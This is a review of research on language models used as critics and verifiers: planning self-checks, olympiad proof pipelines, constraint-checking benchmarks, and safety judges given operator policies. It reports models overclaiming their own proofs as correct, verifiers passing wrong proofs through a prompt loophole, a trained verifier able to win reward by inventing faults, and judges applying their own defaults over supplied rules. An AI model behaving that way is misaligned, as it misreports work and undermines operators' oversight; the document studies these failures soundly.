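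Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, tested verification separately and found that GPT-4 accepted 64 of 345 invalid Blocksworld plans (18.6%). They added three tasks. In the Game of 24, the solver must combine four numbers with basic arithmetic to make 24. In graph colouring, it must colour the points of a network so that no two connected points share a colour. Mystery Blocksworld keeps the rules of Blocksworld but replaces the names of actions and properties with misleading ones.

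| Correct answers out of 100 | GPT-4 alone | With its own critic | With a code check that reports the first error | Up to 15 fresh attempts with a code check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5 | 3 | 38 | 28 |
| Graph colouring | 16 | 2 | 37 | 40 |
| Blocksworld | 40 | 55 | 87 | 68 |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4 | 0 | 8 | 9 |

Using GPT-4 as its own critic reduced the score on every task except Blocksworld, for reasons that differed by task. In graph colouring, the critic accepted only 4.2% of correct colourings, so the loop usually continued past a correct colouring and ended with a worse one. It accepted a higher share of wrong colourings, 6.5%, so its acceptance was slight evidence that a colouring was wrong.

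In the Game of 24 the critic was much better, accepting 79% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones. But the solver was right only 5% of the time, so by the formula for *q*, 71% of the accepted answers would be wrong.

Stechly and colleagues also examined the critic's reasons. When it judged colourings, the critic cited connections that did not exist and often missed the real clash. In the Game of 24, it sometimes worked out that an expression came to 24 and then marked it wrong. A false reason can mislead the solver even when the verdict is right.

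Stechly and colleagues varied the feedback from the code check to test how much the solver gains from good reasons for a rejection. They found that detail made little difference, and that much of the improvement remained when the solver started afresh after every rejection. This holds for three of the four tasks, but in Blocksworld the solver scored 60 when the feedback was only that a plan was wrong and 87 when it included the first faulty step, a large difference for 100 problems.

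In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023), Huang and colleagues studied models that revise their own answers without outside feedback. According to the summary in *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique* (Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4 and Llama-2 both lost accuracy on school mathematics and common-sense questions, partly because they changed correct answers to wrong ones, though stronger models lost less. Stechly and colleagues add that putting missing general information into the first prompt could reproduce some of the gains other researchers had reported for self-correction. This is a reason to be suspicious of the primer in the linear-programming trial.

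### What a better critic prompt can do

Using models from 2024, Bohnet and colleagues at Google DeepMind obtained much better results than the early planning studies, which had made language-model critics look nearly useless for checking rules. Gemini 1.5 Pro solved 49.8% of 600 Blocksworld problems in a single attempt and 85.5% with itself as critic. With a majority vote over five separate critiques of each plan, it solved 89.3%, close to the 91.5% it reached with VAL as the critic. On a delivery-planning task, using itself as critic raised its score from 60.7% to 93.2%, compared with 95.0% with VAL. On Blocksworld, Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved from 68.0% to 89.5% and GPT-4o from 42.8% to 64.2%, but Gemma 2, a smaller open model, did not improve.

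The main change was to the critic, whose prompt contained the rules of the puzzle and a three-step procedure for every action in the plan. The critic looked up the action's preconditions, checked whether they held, and wrote out the resulting arrangement of blocks. Bohnet and colleagues removed these instructions bit by bit and ran each version on 1,000 problems, with the same solver and up to ten rounds of critique and revision.

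| What the critic's prompt contained | Valid first plans | Valid final plans |
|---|---|---|
| The rules and the three-step check of every action | 55.7% | 79.5% |
| The three-step check without the rules | 56.0% | 74.4% |
| An instruction to verify each action, without the steps | 55.2% | 64.0% |
| An instruction to verify the plan by reasoning about it | 56.1% | 57.5% |

Unlike the linear-programming trial, this comparison isolates the critic's effect. Only the critic's prompt changed, so the critic must be responsible for the 22-point difference between the first row and the last. The improvement could have come partly from the text of the critiques, which the solver read before revising, as well as from the verdicts. The critic also sent back far fewer plans with the weakest prompt. That run took about 3,400 model calls, compared with 6,100 for the full prompt and a minimum of 2,000,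 so extra attempts explain some of the difference.

Removing the rules lowered the score by only five points, perhaps because Blocksworld is so well known that the model could recall them from memory. A model could not recall an operator's refund cap this way. Even with the full prompt, most of the critic's mistakes were false acceptances, and false rejections were very rare.

### Olympiad proofs

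The models in these planning trials did not use the long built-in reasoning of more recent ones, and Ren and colleagues turned it off in the solvers that had it. But researchers have tested loops with reasoning models on mathematical proofs, and several of the results are impressive.

*Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline* (Huang and Yang, 2025) describes a loop built for the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students in which every answer needs a full proof. The solver writes a proof and improves it once before any review. The verifier, which runs on the same model, then checks the proof line by line. It reports critical errors, which break the argument, and justification gaps, where a step may be true but lacks support. An optional step removes mistaken complaints before the solver revises. The pipeline accepts a proof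 only after it passes five reviews.

The pipeline solved five of the six 2025 problems with Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-4 or GPT-5 in both roles, using several runs of the whole procedure. Without the pipeline, when each model wrote 32 solutions and picked its best, they scored 31.6%, 21.4% and 38.1%, respectively. MathArena, a project that evaluates models on recent competitions, ran the pipeline on a university contest and found that it raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 57.7% to 94.5%.

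These gains are large enough to take seriously, but they come from the whole procedure. Gemini 2.5 Pro almost always used up its reasoning budget on the first draft, so the improvement step helped by giving it a second budget before the verifier had read anything. Huang and Yang noticed that proofs improved at this step. They did not measure the verifier's error rates, but their impression from long use was that it rarely missed a critical error.

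In some later tests, the pipeline's internal reviews missed serious errors. Luong and colleagues ran the pipeline with Gemini 2.5 Pro on the advanced part of IMO-ProofBench, a set of 30 difficult problems. *Escaping the Cognitive Well* (Dang, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) reports that on 28 of the 30 problems, the pipeline produced a solution that received full marks in five separate internal reviews, but most of these solutions were completely wrong. Human experts gave the pipeline a score of 24%.

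Dang and colleagues reran the pipeline once and found a single false pass, which is a large and unresolved difference. The solver's summary described the solution that passed as incomplete, with two partial results proved and the last step unproved. Dang and colleagues attribute the false passes to a loophole in the verifier's prompt. Huang and Yang had told the solver to present partial results honestly when it could not finish, and the verifier to check that every step was rigorous. A correct proof of part of the problem can meet that standard. In the same way, a critic that checks a refund reply for its amount, clause and length might accept one that never answers the customer's complaint.

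### Training the critic, or making it stricter

In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) at DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, trained a model, the verifier, to review proofs. They rewarded it for matching the scores mathematicians gave to machine-written proofs (1 for complete, 0.5 for sound with minor errors and 0 for fundamentally flawed). The verifier could earn this reward by guessing that a proof was bad and inventing a fault, so they trained a second model to check whether the reported faults were real. The average quality of the verifier's analyses, as judged by the second model, rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while its scores stayed equally accurate.

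Before special training, when the solver was asked to write a proof and assess it in the same response, it tended to claim the proof was correct even when the separate verifier easily found flaws. Shao and colleagues corrected this by basing about a quarter of the solver's reward on accurate self-assessment.

For the hardest problems, the final model wrote 64 proofs and reviewed each one 64 times. It revised the best of them for up to 16 rounds, stopping early if one passed all 64 reviews. Mathematicians then marked the highest-scoring proofs. The system solved five of the six Olympiad problems of 2025. On the 2024 Putnam, a contest for North American undergraduates, it scored 118 out of 120; the best human score was 90. The proofs that fully solved a problem had passed all 64 reviews. On the problems it did not solve, the model usually identified real faults in its own proofs.

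This is good evidence that a language model acting as a critic can tell good solutions from bad ones, though it comes from only 24 contest problems. Shao and colleagues did not have the experts mark single attempts at the same problems, so the expert marks do not show how much the loop added. Their chart of improvement over successive revisions uses marks from their own verifier. Dang and colleagues estimate that the full procedure costs about $3,000 per problem.

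Dang and colleagues looked for a method that uses fewer resources. They describe a "cognitive well", in which repeated revision leads to a wrong proof that both solver and critic rate as nearly correct. When their loop stalls, it extracts the unproven claims on which a proof depends and gives each one to a fresh solver as a separate problem, together with its negation. If the solver proves the negation, the original approach has to be abandoned.

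On the 30 IMO-ProofBench problems, this pipeline raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 23.8% in a single call to 85.7%. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, it scored 87.6% at about $9 per problem. An automatic grader with a reference solution assigned these scores. Human graders largely agreed with the automatic grader on runs with two other Gemini models. But on a separate set of 1,000 marked solutions, it gave at least six points out of seven to 32% of the solutions that humans had given five or fewer.

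Dang and colleagues also tested the solver–critic loop without the step that tests claims separately. They gave this loop, with Gemini 2.5 Pro, up to about 2.1 million tokens per problem, as many as the full pipeline used on its hardest problem. It scored 34.3%, compared with 55% for the full pipeline. On one problem, this loop's critic gave a completely wrong proof six points out of seven, and the solver made no further progress.

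They also found that the critic that best matched human marks was not the best one to use in the pipeline. On the 1,000 marked solutions, their strict critic gave high marks to 17% of the poor solutions and low marks to 26% of the good ones. When the critic could also read three earlier attempts at the same problem, it matched the human marks more closely, giving high marks to 27% of the poor solutions and low marks to 9% of the good ones, but the pipeline performed worse. This supports Nowicki and Bhat's preference for strictness over the instruction that Ren and colleagues gave their critic, at least when the pipeline can run more rounds and keeps its best earlier draft.

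### From proofs to policy parameters

The proof trials make it hard to argue that a language model cannot reliably apply a demanding written standard to the same model's work. They are encouraging for constraints that need judgement, such as the rule against admitting liability, provided that the operator can pay for repeated reviews. Checking a proof takes far more reasoning than comparing 65 dollars with a cap of 50, but a model that can check proofs may still not enforce the cap.

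But the standard in these trials never changes. A valid proof is valid for every operator, and models see examples of sound and unsound arguments throughout their training. Shao and colleagues also trained their verifier on the marking scheme it later applied. A refund cap, by contrast, is arbitrary and may be 50 dollars one month and 30 the next. None of the proof trials changed the standard to check whether the verdicts changed with it, so a critic could do well in all of them and still judge refunds by its own standard instead of the operator's cap.

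The trials count the problems that a pipeline solves, and a contest penalizes a wrong proof only by withholding points. An operator such as a shop needs to know how many of the replies that its critic accepts break a rule. Huang and Yang's pipeline did well on the first measure in the 2025 Olympiad but, according to Luong and colleagues, very badly on the second when the problems changed.

Mystery Blocksworld is closer to an operator's situation because its misleading names prevent a model from relying on what it already knows about the puzzle, so the critic has to take the rules from its prompt. In 2024, Stechly and colleagues found that GPT-4 rejected 97% of valid plans in this version. Bohnet and colleagues used Gemini 1.5 Pro with the step-by-step check and raised the share of valid plans from 22.3% to 35.2%, and to 37.8% with voting. The same solver reached 37.3% with VAL as the checker,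 so the remaining failures probably came more from the solver than from the critic. In this trial, a model applied unfamiliar written rules about as usefully as code, but the rules were the same for every problem and none contained a number that an operator could change.

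## How accurately critics check individual constraints

A pipeline's overall score depends on both the critic's accuracy and the solver's ability to repair a draft. To measure the critic alone, researchers give it finished outputs with a list of constraints and compare its verdicts with trusted labels.

*MCJudgeBench* (Lee, Koh and colleagues, 2026) contains 141 instructions with 653 constraints in total. The answers come from a small model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, because stronger models satisfy nearly every constraint and leave few violations for a critic to find. Human annotators labelled each constraint "yes" (satisfied), "partial" or "no". For example, one instruction asks for two sentences without the letter "e", and the answer ends with "A fox hops near a lone tree." The labels are "yes" for the number of sentences and for grammar, but "no" for avoiding the letter.

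The constraints fall into eight types, according to what a critic has to do to check them.

| Type | What the critic checks | Constraints |
|---|---|---|
| Component | required sections or pieces of information are present | 190 |
| Content | the output is the right kind of text, such as a summary | 118 |
| Factuality or rationality | claims are correct or plausible, judged by outside knowledge | 99 |
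| Faithfulness | claims match the material supplied | 88 |
| Numeric | counts and limits | 76 |
| Format | JSON, tables, headings and other layout | 70 |
| Style | tone, voice and register | 51 |
| Lexicon | particular words or symbols | 25 |

The counts add up to more than 653 because 64 constraints have more than one type. In the refund pipeline, the word range is a numeric constraint and the three JSON fields are a format constraint. The requirement that the cited clause cover the customer's complaint is closest to a faithfulness constraint.

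### The base-rate problem

Of the 653 labels, 555 are "yes", 65 are "no" and 33 are "partial". A critic that always answered "yes" would therefore be right about 85.0% of the constraints. Its false acceptance rate would be 100%, because it would accept all 98 constraints that the answers did not fully satisfy.

Lee and colleagues therefore also report macro-F1. The F1 score for a label is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of the critic's uses of that label that are right) and recall (the share of constraints deserving the label that receive it). Macro-F1 is the plain average of the F1 scores for the three labels. The critic that always answers "yes" has a precision of 85% and a recall of 100% on that label, for an F1 of 0.92. It scores zero on the other two labels, so its macro-F1 is only 0.31.

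Lee and colleagues tested seven models, four of them both with and without reasoning. The table shows most of the results. The last column gives the share of constraints whose label changed at least once when the same critic answered the same prompt five times.

| Critic | Accuracy | Macro-F1 | Changed in five repeats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always "yes" | 85.0% | 0.31 | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, reasoning | 85.8% | 0.60 | 6.6% |
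| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 85.5% | 0.52 | 7.4% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 85.3% | 0.53 | 24.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, reasoning | 84.8% | 0.60 | 14.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, reasoning | 82.8% | 0.64 | 5.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 82.2% | 0.59 | 2.9% |
| GPT-5.2, reasoning | 80.9% | 0.62 | 14.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 77.5% | 0.59 | 9.5% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 77.0% | 0.44 | 35.4% |

Only three of the 11 runs were more accurate than the critic that always answers "yes". The best of them, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got about five more constraints right than that critic. Every model easily beat the always-"yes" critic on macro-F1, which also ranks the models differently. GPT-5.2 without reasoning is almost last by accuracy but has a higher macro-F1 than Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, which is second by accuracy.

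GPT-5.2's accuracy is low partly because it is too strict. Without reasoning, it got 147 labels wrong, but only 98 constraints had a correct label other than "yes". At least 49 of its errors were therefore objections to constraints that the answer had satisfied, or 9% of all satisfied constraints. If these errors were independent, a pipeline that sent back every reply GPT-5.2 objected to would reject at least 37% of fully compliant replies with five constraints.

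The critics did best on "yes", less well on "no" and worst on "partial". Most of them labelled a partly satisfied constraint "yes" more often than "partial". For an operator these are false acceptances, since a JSON object with two of its three required fields will break the program that reads it. A critic that answers "no" instead of "partial" also loses marks in the benchmark, although a pipeline would be right to reject the reply. A false acceptance rate therefore cannot be calculated from accuracy or macro-F1. With only 33 "partial" labels, small differences in macro-F1 also mean little.

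### How stable the verdicts are

Lee and colleagues call the changes in the last column intrinsic inconsistency, because the repeats differ only in the randomness with which the model picks its words. They also measured procedural inconsistency by minimizing that randomness and changing the form of the task without changing the correct labels. Reordering the constraints, changing the list's layout or moving sections of the prompt altered between 2.9% of labels (Gemini 3.1 Pro) and 10.5% (Llama 3.2 3B). In a separate test, paraphrasing or rearranging the answer altered between 3.6% and 7.5% of labels.

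Changes in form corrected about as many labels as they made incorrect, so an unstable critic is not necessarily lenient. But if a solver submits the same violation in every round of a loop, an unstable critic has several chances to accept it.

A stable critic isn't necessarily accurate, so an operator who gets the same verdict from two runs of a review learns little about whether it is right. Claude Haiku 4.5 without reasoning was the most stable critic over five repeats, but its macro-F1 was in the middle of the range. Reasoning raised macro-F1 for all four models tested with and without it, but made Haiku's labels change almost five times as often.

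Some critics also failed to return their verdicts in the required format. If unreadable verdicts count as changes, the share of Llama 3.2 3B's verdicts that change under altered prompts rises from 10.5% to 27.6%. A pipeline needs a rule for verdicts that can't be parsed. If the rule is to accept the solver's answer, a formatting error by the critic can let through an answer that violates a constraint.

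### Deliberate and accidental violations

Canaverde, Alves and colleagues (2026) report much better figures in *SEQUOR*, a benchmark of long conversations. They needed a critic to score the conversations, so they first tested four candidates. They paired 500 constraints with 500 tasks and told Gemini 3 Flash Preview and GPT-5.2 to each write two answers for every pair, one that satisfied the constraint and one that violated it. Half the answers were meant to violate the constraint, so a critic that always said "yes" would score only 50%.

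| Critic | Violating answers accepted | Compliant answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-oss-120B | 0.7% | 11.5% |
| GLM-4.7 | 1.3% | 8.9% |
| Qwen3-235B Thinking | 1.6% | 11.9% |
| Qwen3-235B Instruct | 1.7% | 15.1% |

If a solver violated 15% of constraints, roughly the share in MCJudgeBench, and the critic had GPT-oss-120B's error rates, only about 0.1% of the constraints the critic accepted as satisfied would actually be violated. There are good reasons not to expect a rate this low in practice.

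Deliberate violations are likely to be large and to run through the whole answer, while accidental ones are often small and local, like the three short words with an "e" in the example above. A model trying to break a 120-word limit may write 300 words, which a critic can see without counting, but a solver trying to stay within the limit may write 131.

The constraints were also easier to judge than most, because Canaverde and colleagues kept only those on which three models all gave the same verdict in at least 70% of the contexts tried. The same three models were among the four critics they then tested.

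The true false rejection rates may be lower than the measured 9% to 15%. Canaverde and colleagues labelled answers "compliant" based on the instruction given to the writer, and checked only some of them by hand. A model asked to satisfy a constraint sometimes fails, and if a critic correctly rejected such an answer, the table would list it as a false rejection.

### Training a critic to check constraints

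Wen, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *IF-CRITIC*, tested critics on answers that models wrote in the ordinary way, and trained their own critic. Their system consists of a checklist generator and a critic, both built on a 14-billion-parameter model. The generator lists the constraints in an instruction. The critic then goes through the list in a single pass and writes a short explanation and a verdict for each constraint.

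The checklist generator learned from lists written by DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model. In a manual inspection of 1,000 test cases, 97.5% of the generator's lists were entirely correct. To train the critic, Wen and colleagues gathered 55,000 instructions with two answers each and had DeepSeek-R1 write five critiques of every answer. They then selected the best critique of each constraint in four steps.

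1. Two other models check whether each explanation is correct and whether the verdict follows from it. This step removed 11.3% of the data.
2. If the constraint concerns length, a model picks out the relevant passage, a script counts it, and DeepSeek-R1 revises its critique using the count.
3. The majority verdict becomes the label, unless fewer than 75% of the remaining critiques agree with it, in which case the constraint is dropped.
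4. Among the explanations that support the majority verdict, the one most similar to the others goes into the training data.

In a manual check of 353 of the resulting verdicts, 96% were correct. The critic first learned to imitate the selected critiques. It then trained on pairs of critiques that differed only at the constraints where one critique had the wrong verdict, so that the training signal came from the mistakes.

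Wen and colleagues compared the critic, IF-CRITIC, with general models on four test sets containing 5,335 labelled constraints, 24% of them violated. People labelled three of the sets, and code labelled the fourth, Multi-IF. IF-CRITIC had an average F1 of 0.866 over satisfied and violated constraints, slightly above the 0.857 of the best general model, Gemini 3 Pro.

We can calculate false acceptance rates from these results. Let *E* be the number of wrong verdicts, *F*₊ the F1 score on satisfied constraints and *F*₋ the F1 score on violated ones. The definition of F1 implies that the critic correctly accepted *E* × *F*₊ / (2(1 − *F*₊)) constraints and correctly rejected *E* × *F*₋ / (2(1 − *F*₋)). These two numbers and *E* add up to the total number of constraints, so we can solve for *E*.

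In the first test set, EvalCritic, 406 of the 1,411 constraints were violated. GPT-4.1 had an F1 score of 0.883 on satisfied constraints and 0.560 on violated ones, which corresponds to about 261 errors and 166 correct rejections. It therefore accepted about 240 of the 406 violations, or 59%. The table gives false acceptance rates calculated this way, assuming every verdict was readable. All the critics judged the whole checklist at once.

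| Critic | EvalCritic | CFBench | TRACE | Multi-IF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IF-CRITIC | 23% | 24% | 26% | 16% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 29% | 24% | 41% | 8% |
| o4-mini | 31% | 31% | 40% | 9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 59% | 50% | 61% | 24% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 83% | 72% | 79% | 59% |

The same calculation gives false rejection rates of between 1% and 8%. These critics were mostly too lenient, whereas those that Canaverde and colleagues tested were too strict. The comparison is loose because the models differ, but it fits the idea that accidental violations are much harder to notice than deliberate ones. A high F1 score can also be misleading, since GPT-4.1 scored 0.883 on satisfied constraints while missing more than half of the violations.

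Training helped a good deal. IF-CRITIC missed about a third as many violations as Qwen2.5-72B, a model from the same family with five times as many parameters. Among the general models, Gemini 3 Pro and o4-mini, which reason before answering, did far better than the two that don't. IF-CRITIC's advantage over these two depended on the test set and was clearest on TRACE. On CFBench, it beat o4-mini but only matched Gemini 3 Pro, and on Multi-IF it missed about twice as many violations as either. It also led on EvalCritic, but that test set came from the IF-CRITIC team's own data and used the team's checklist generator.

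The models without built-in reasoning checked constraints more accurately when they judged them one at a time, with GPT-4.1's average F1 rising from 0.771 to 0.794. Most of the reasoning models, including o4-mini, did better when given the whole checklist at once, which is also cheaper.

### Counting, wording and format

The most direct comparison by constraint type comes from Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Auxiliary Constraints to Resolve Instruction Following in Large Reasoning Models*. They compared automatic verdicts on 1,000 constraints with those of three expert annotators. Besides the share of verdicts that agreed, they report Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

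κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected if both sides answered at random but kept their usual shares of "yes" and "no". A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. The critic that always answers "yes" in MCJudgeBench has observed and expected agreement of 85% each, so its kappa is 0.

| Constraint type | Agreement with experts | Kappa |
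|---|---|---|
| Length in words or characters | 71.2% | 0.48 |
| Logical or relational rules | 82.8% | 0.68 |
| Formatting | 84.5% | 0.71 |
| Semantic requirements | 86.4% | 0.74 |
| Required keywords | 91.0% | 0.81 |

These figures are for a single language model acting as critic. Length was clearly the weakest type, and a model that judged its own outputs did worse still, with a kappa of 0.42. (With yes-or-no verdicts, 71.2% agreement allows a kappa of at most 0.47, so the reported 0.48 can't be exactly right, but the discrepancy is too small to affect the ranking.)

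Zhao and colleagues also give a false positive rate of 18.6% for length, but where they introduce it, they don't explain whether a "positive" is an accepted output or a detected violation. Their scoring assigns 1 to a satisfied constraint, which suggests that the figure is the false acceptance rate. With either meaning, if they used "false positive rate" in its standard sense, the other error rate must be above 28.8%, because the overall error of 28.8% is a weighted average of the two.

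An earlier version of IF-CRITIC also struggled with length, though it handled other checkable constraints well, so Wen and colleagues added the counting script. Removing that step lowered the average F1 on Multi-IF from 0.895 to 0.825, and on three of the four test sets it hurt performance more than removing any other single filtering step.

More recent models are probably better at checking length than the ones Zhao and colleagues tested, which date from 2025 or earlier. In Wen and colleagues' tests, Gemini 3 Pro and o4-mini missed only 8% to 9% of violations on Multi-IF, which mixes length limits with other constraints that code can check, but the results for length aren't reported separately. A reasoning model can count words one by one before giving a verdict. Even so, the results of Zhao and colleagues' length-checking scripts matched the experts' judgments every time.

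Critics are better at checking wording, at least when they only have to find a required keyword. A rule such as "do not promise any further compensation" is harder to check because a reply could break it in many different words. Formatting falls in between, though code is more reliable for catching small errors such as a missing bracket.

### Content, tone and legal rules

A kappa of 0.74 on semantic requirements is not far below human agreement. Three annotators independently labelled a tenth of MCJudgeBench, and their pairwise kappas ranged from 0.81 to 0.93. Lee and colleagues broke down inconsistency, but not accuracy, by constraint type. They found that several commercial models changed their labels most often on faithfulness constraints when the form of the prompt or answer changed. A verdict on whether clause 7 covers a late parcel may therefore depend partly on how the operator lays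 out the critic's prompt.

*Deconstructing Instruction-Following* (Purpura, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports seemingly good agreement between GPT-4o-mini and human experts on tone and business rules. The researchers used the model to judge marketing emails, product reviews and similar texts, and had two experts judge 250 of the answers. The model's agreement with the experts was 0.82 and 0.83, while the experts' agreement with each other was 0.94.

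The paper doesn't name its agreement statistic. If the figures are kappas, the critic did better than the one Zhao and colleagues tested on semantic requirements. If they are simple proportions of agreement, the result is about the same as theirs and has the same base-rate problem. In the main experiment, GPT-4o-mini judged that at least 99% of the outputs from each of seven models kept to the requested tone, and it passed outputs just as often on contradictions and clarity of purpose. If the experts also approved of most answers, a critic that approved everything would have agreed with them about as often. The pass mark was also low, since the critic scored each text from 0 to 10 and a 5, which its prompt described as neutral, apparently counted as compliance.

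The business and legal rules in that study required accurate product details, unambiguous language and no superlatives without a source. The critic passed nearly all outputs on the ambiguity rule, but only 66% to 79% on the superlatives rule. The agreement figures cover all the rules together, so they don't show whether the critic's objections to superlatives were right.

A critic can check for unsupported superlatives by finding words like "best" and looking for a source. The ban on admitting liability is harder to check, because no list of words defines an admission. None of these benchmarks tests such a rule, so the shop would have to measure its critic on its own replies, using violations its solver made by accident. With 100 violating replies, a measured false acceptance rate of 30% would have a margin of error of about nine percentage points. If the solver breaks the rule in 5% of replies,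 people would have to read about 2,000 replies to find 100 violations.

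## Does the critic apply the parameters it is given?

To test whether a critic applies the operator's parameters or its own standard, an experimenter has to keep the output fixed and change the instructions.

### The parameter-swap test

If a refund reply offers 40 dollars, the critic should accept it under a 50-dollar cap and reject it under a 30-dollar cap. Only the cap may differ between the two reviews, so the reply itself must not mention one.

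| Under a 50-dollar cap | Under a 30-dollar cap | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| accepts | rejects | the verdict follows the cap |
| accepts | accepts | the critic ignores the cap and finds 40 dollars reasonable |
| rejects | rejects | the critic finds 40 dollars too generous, or objects to something else |
| rejects | accepts | the critic reversed the comparison, or its verdicts are unstable |

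One pair of verdicts is weak evidence, because a critic that accepts replies at random with probability *a* produces the correct pair with probability *a*(1 − *a*), which can be as high as 25%. With many replies, the operator can compare the share of verdicts that change with the share that should change. Repeating some reviews under the same cap shows how many verdicts change by chance, and running some with no cap shows the critic's default. Some of the amounts should be close to the cap, because a critic that rejects 300 dollars under a 30-dollar cap might still accept 31 dollars.

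A failure can have four causes, each with its own remedy:

- The cap never reached the critic, for example because the operator wrote it only in the solver's instructions.
- The cap changed on the way. A step that summarises the policy may have turned "must not exceed 30 dollars" into "keep refunds modest".
- The critic read the cap but applied its own default.
- The rule was ambiguous. It may not say whether a 15-dollar voucher counts towards the cap.

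An operator who logs the critic's full prompt can see whether the cap is missing or garbled. If the cap is stated correctly, two people can apply the rule to the same replies the critic judged. If they disagree with each other, the rule needs rewriting. If they agree with each other but not with the critic, the critic is probably applying a default instead of the cap.

### Missing and altered rules

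Some critics accept almost everything when they aren't given the rules. *LPG* (Li, Zhao and Xiao, 2026) tested models on checking content against a list of rules, with and without the list. The models were Qwen3-4B, a small general model run with and without reasoning, and DynaGuard-8B, which is trained to apply whatever rules an operator supplies. Without the list, accuracy fell by 12 to 20 percentage points and F1 fell below 6%, because the models classified almost everything as safe. A refund critic that never received the cap would probably do the same, and its high acceptance rate might reassure the operator.

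But a missing rule can also go unnoticed because it makes no difference. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini and colleagues, 2026) tested how accurately 13 models classified requests as safe or unsafe. Removing the definition of "unsafe" changed average accuracy by no more than 0.02. The models could do without the definition because it resembled those that AI companies use in training. Accuracy on a conventional policy therefore doesn't show that a critic is applying the policy it was given.

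Rules also change when researchers reuse them. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025), a critical review of language models as judges, traced how three papers used the same benchmark of news summaries. The benchmark's human annotators had rated fluency, defined as whether individual sentences were well written and grammatical, from 1 to 5. One paper used its own definition and a scale of 1 to 3. Another kept the definition but called the bottom of the scale "disfluency", a term for a speech disorder. The third gave its model judge no definition. All three still compared their judges' scores with the original human ratings.

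Small changes of wording have less effect, though some critics are more sensitive to them than they should be. Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, had models judge records of AI agents' actions against a written safety policy. They rewrote the policy in ways that three human annotators certified as equivalent, and measured how many more verdicts changed than when the prompt stayed the same. Moving the exceptions from the individual rules to a section at the front changed an extra 9.1% of DeepSeek-V3.2's verdicts, and between 6% and 7% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. Changing the sentence structure changed an extra 10.4% of Gemini 3 Flash's verdicts. GPT-5.6 Sol, the only frontier model in the test, showed no extra changes, though it changed 6.3% of its verdicts when the prompt was identical.

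Weng and colleagues also softened "must not" to "should avoid", which does alter the policy. For all four smaller models, this changed fewer verdicts than moving the exceptions did. A summariser that weakens a verb may therefore do less harm than one that rearranges the document. However, none of these rewrites altered a number, and the critic cannot recover the 30 dollars if a summary leaves it out.

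The order of the rules can matter too. When Li and colleagues shuffled the rules, DynaGuard's accuracy fell from 81.7% to 74.2%, while Qwen3-4B with reasoning stayed at about 77%.

### The critic's own default

Several recent models read an operator's policy at run time instead of learning fixed categories of harm. *ADAGUARD* (Kazemi Rad, Dai and colleagues, 2026) trains one such model and compares it with others on policies absent from its training data. The models screen users' requests, but they do the same task as a critic, reading a text and a list of policies and returning a verdict on each policy. The table gives F1 scores for whole examples, and an example counts as a violation if it breaks any listed policy.

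| Model | How it came to judge policies | F1 on unseen policies |
|---|---|---|
| ShieldGemma-9B | training on fixed categories | 71.2% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | training on fixed categories | 73.7% |
| WildGuard-7B | training on fixed categories | 77.5% |
| DynaGuard-8B | training on supplied policies | 79.6% |
| gpt-oss-20b | no special training | 85.9% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | training on supplied policies | 86.7% |
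| AdaGuard (Gemma 4 E4B) | training on supplied policies | 88.2% |
| Gemma 4 26B | no special training | 88.8% |

The best models did well, but the test doesn't show how much they relied on the policies. WildGuard, which learned a fixed set of categories, came within about two points of DynaGuard. Kazemi Rad and colleagues had a language model write the policies from the categories in public safety datasets, so a model with an ordinary sense of what is harmful could get many of the answers right, but a critic couldn't work out a refund cap that way. The researchers acknowledge that they haven't fully tested badly specified policies or used policies from a live deployment.

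AdaGuard was much weaker on difficult cases, where three models had tended to disagree about the verdict. Its per-policy F1 was 90.0% on easy cases and 63.5% on difficult ones. Reasoning helped on balance, but by the end of training it corrected about 23% of the verdicts it was used on and changed about 17% from right to wrong. gpt-oss-safeguard scored 86.7% at its lowest reasoning setting and 77.7% at its highest, which used eight times as many tokens.

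Li and colleagues ran a test closer to a parameter swap. They removed only the violated rule from each list, so the content now complied and the verdict should have changed to safe. Qwen3-4B changed its verdict in 64% of cases, or 82% with reasoning, but DynaGuard did so in only 36%. The comparison is a little uncertain, because a model that missed the violation under the full list had already judged the content safe. Even so, the result suggests that training a model to apply supplied policies can make it less sensitive to the particular rules it is given. Li and colleagues responded by training a model that must include the number of the violated rule in its verdict. An operator can require the same of a general model, which at least makes it easy to spot an objection that no rule supports.

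In their main experiment, Alloula and colleagues kept the requests fixed and changed the policy. Professional annotators had labelled each request with a category and a severity level, which determined the correct verdict under any new policy. Under one altered policy, every mention of self-harm was safe and every mention of sexual content was unsafe. Under another, even neutral questions about sensitive subjects, such as a request for resources on self-harm, were unsafe. On a set of 779 items in French, Arabic, Korean and Japanese, more than 15% of verdicts should have changed. On average only 5% did, so the models made at most about a third of the necessary changes.

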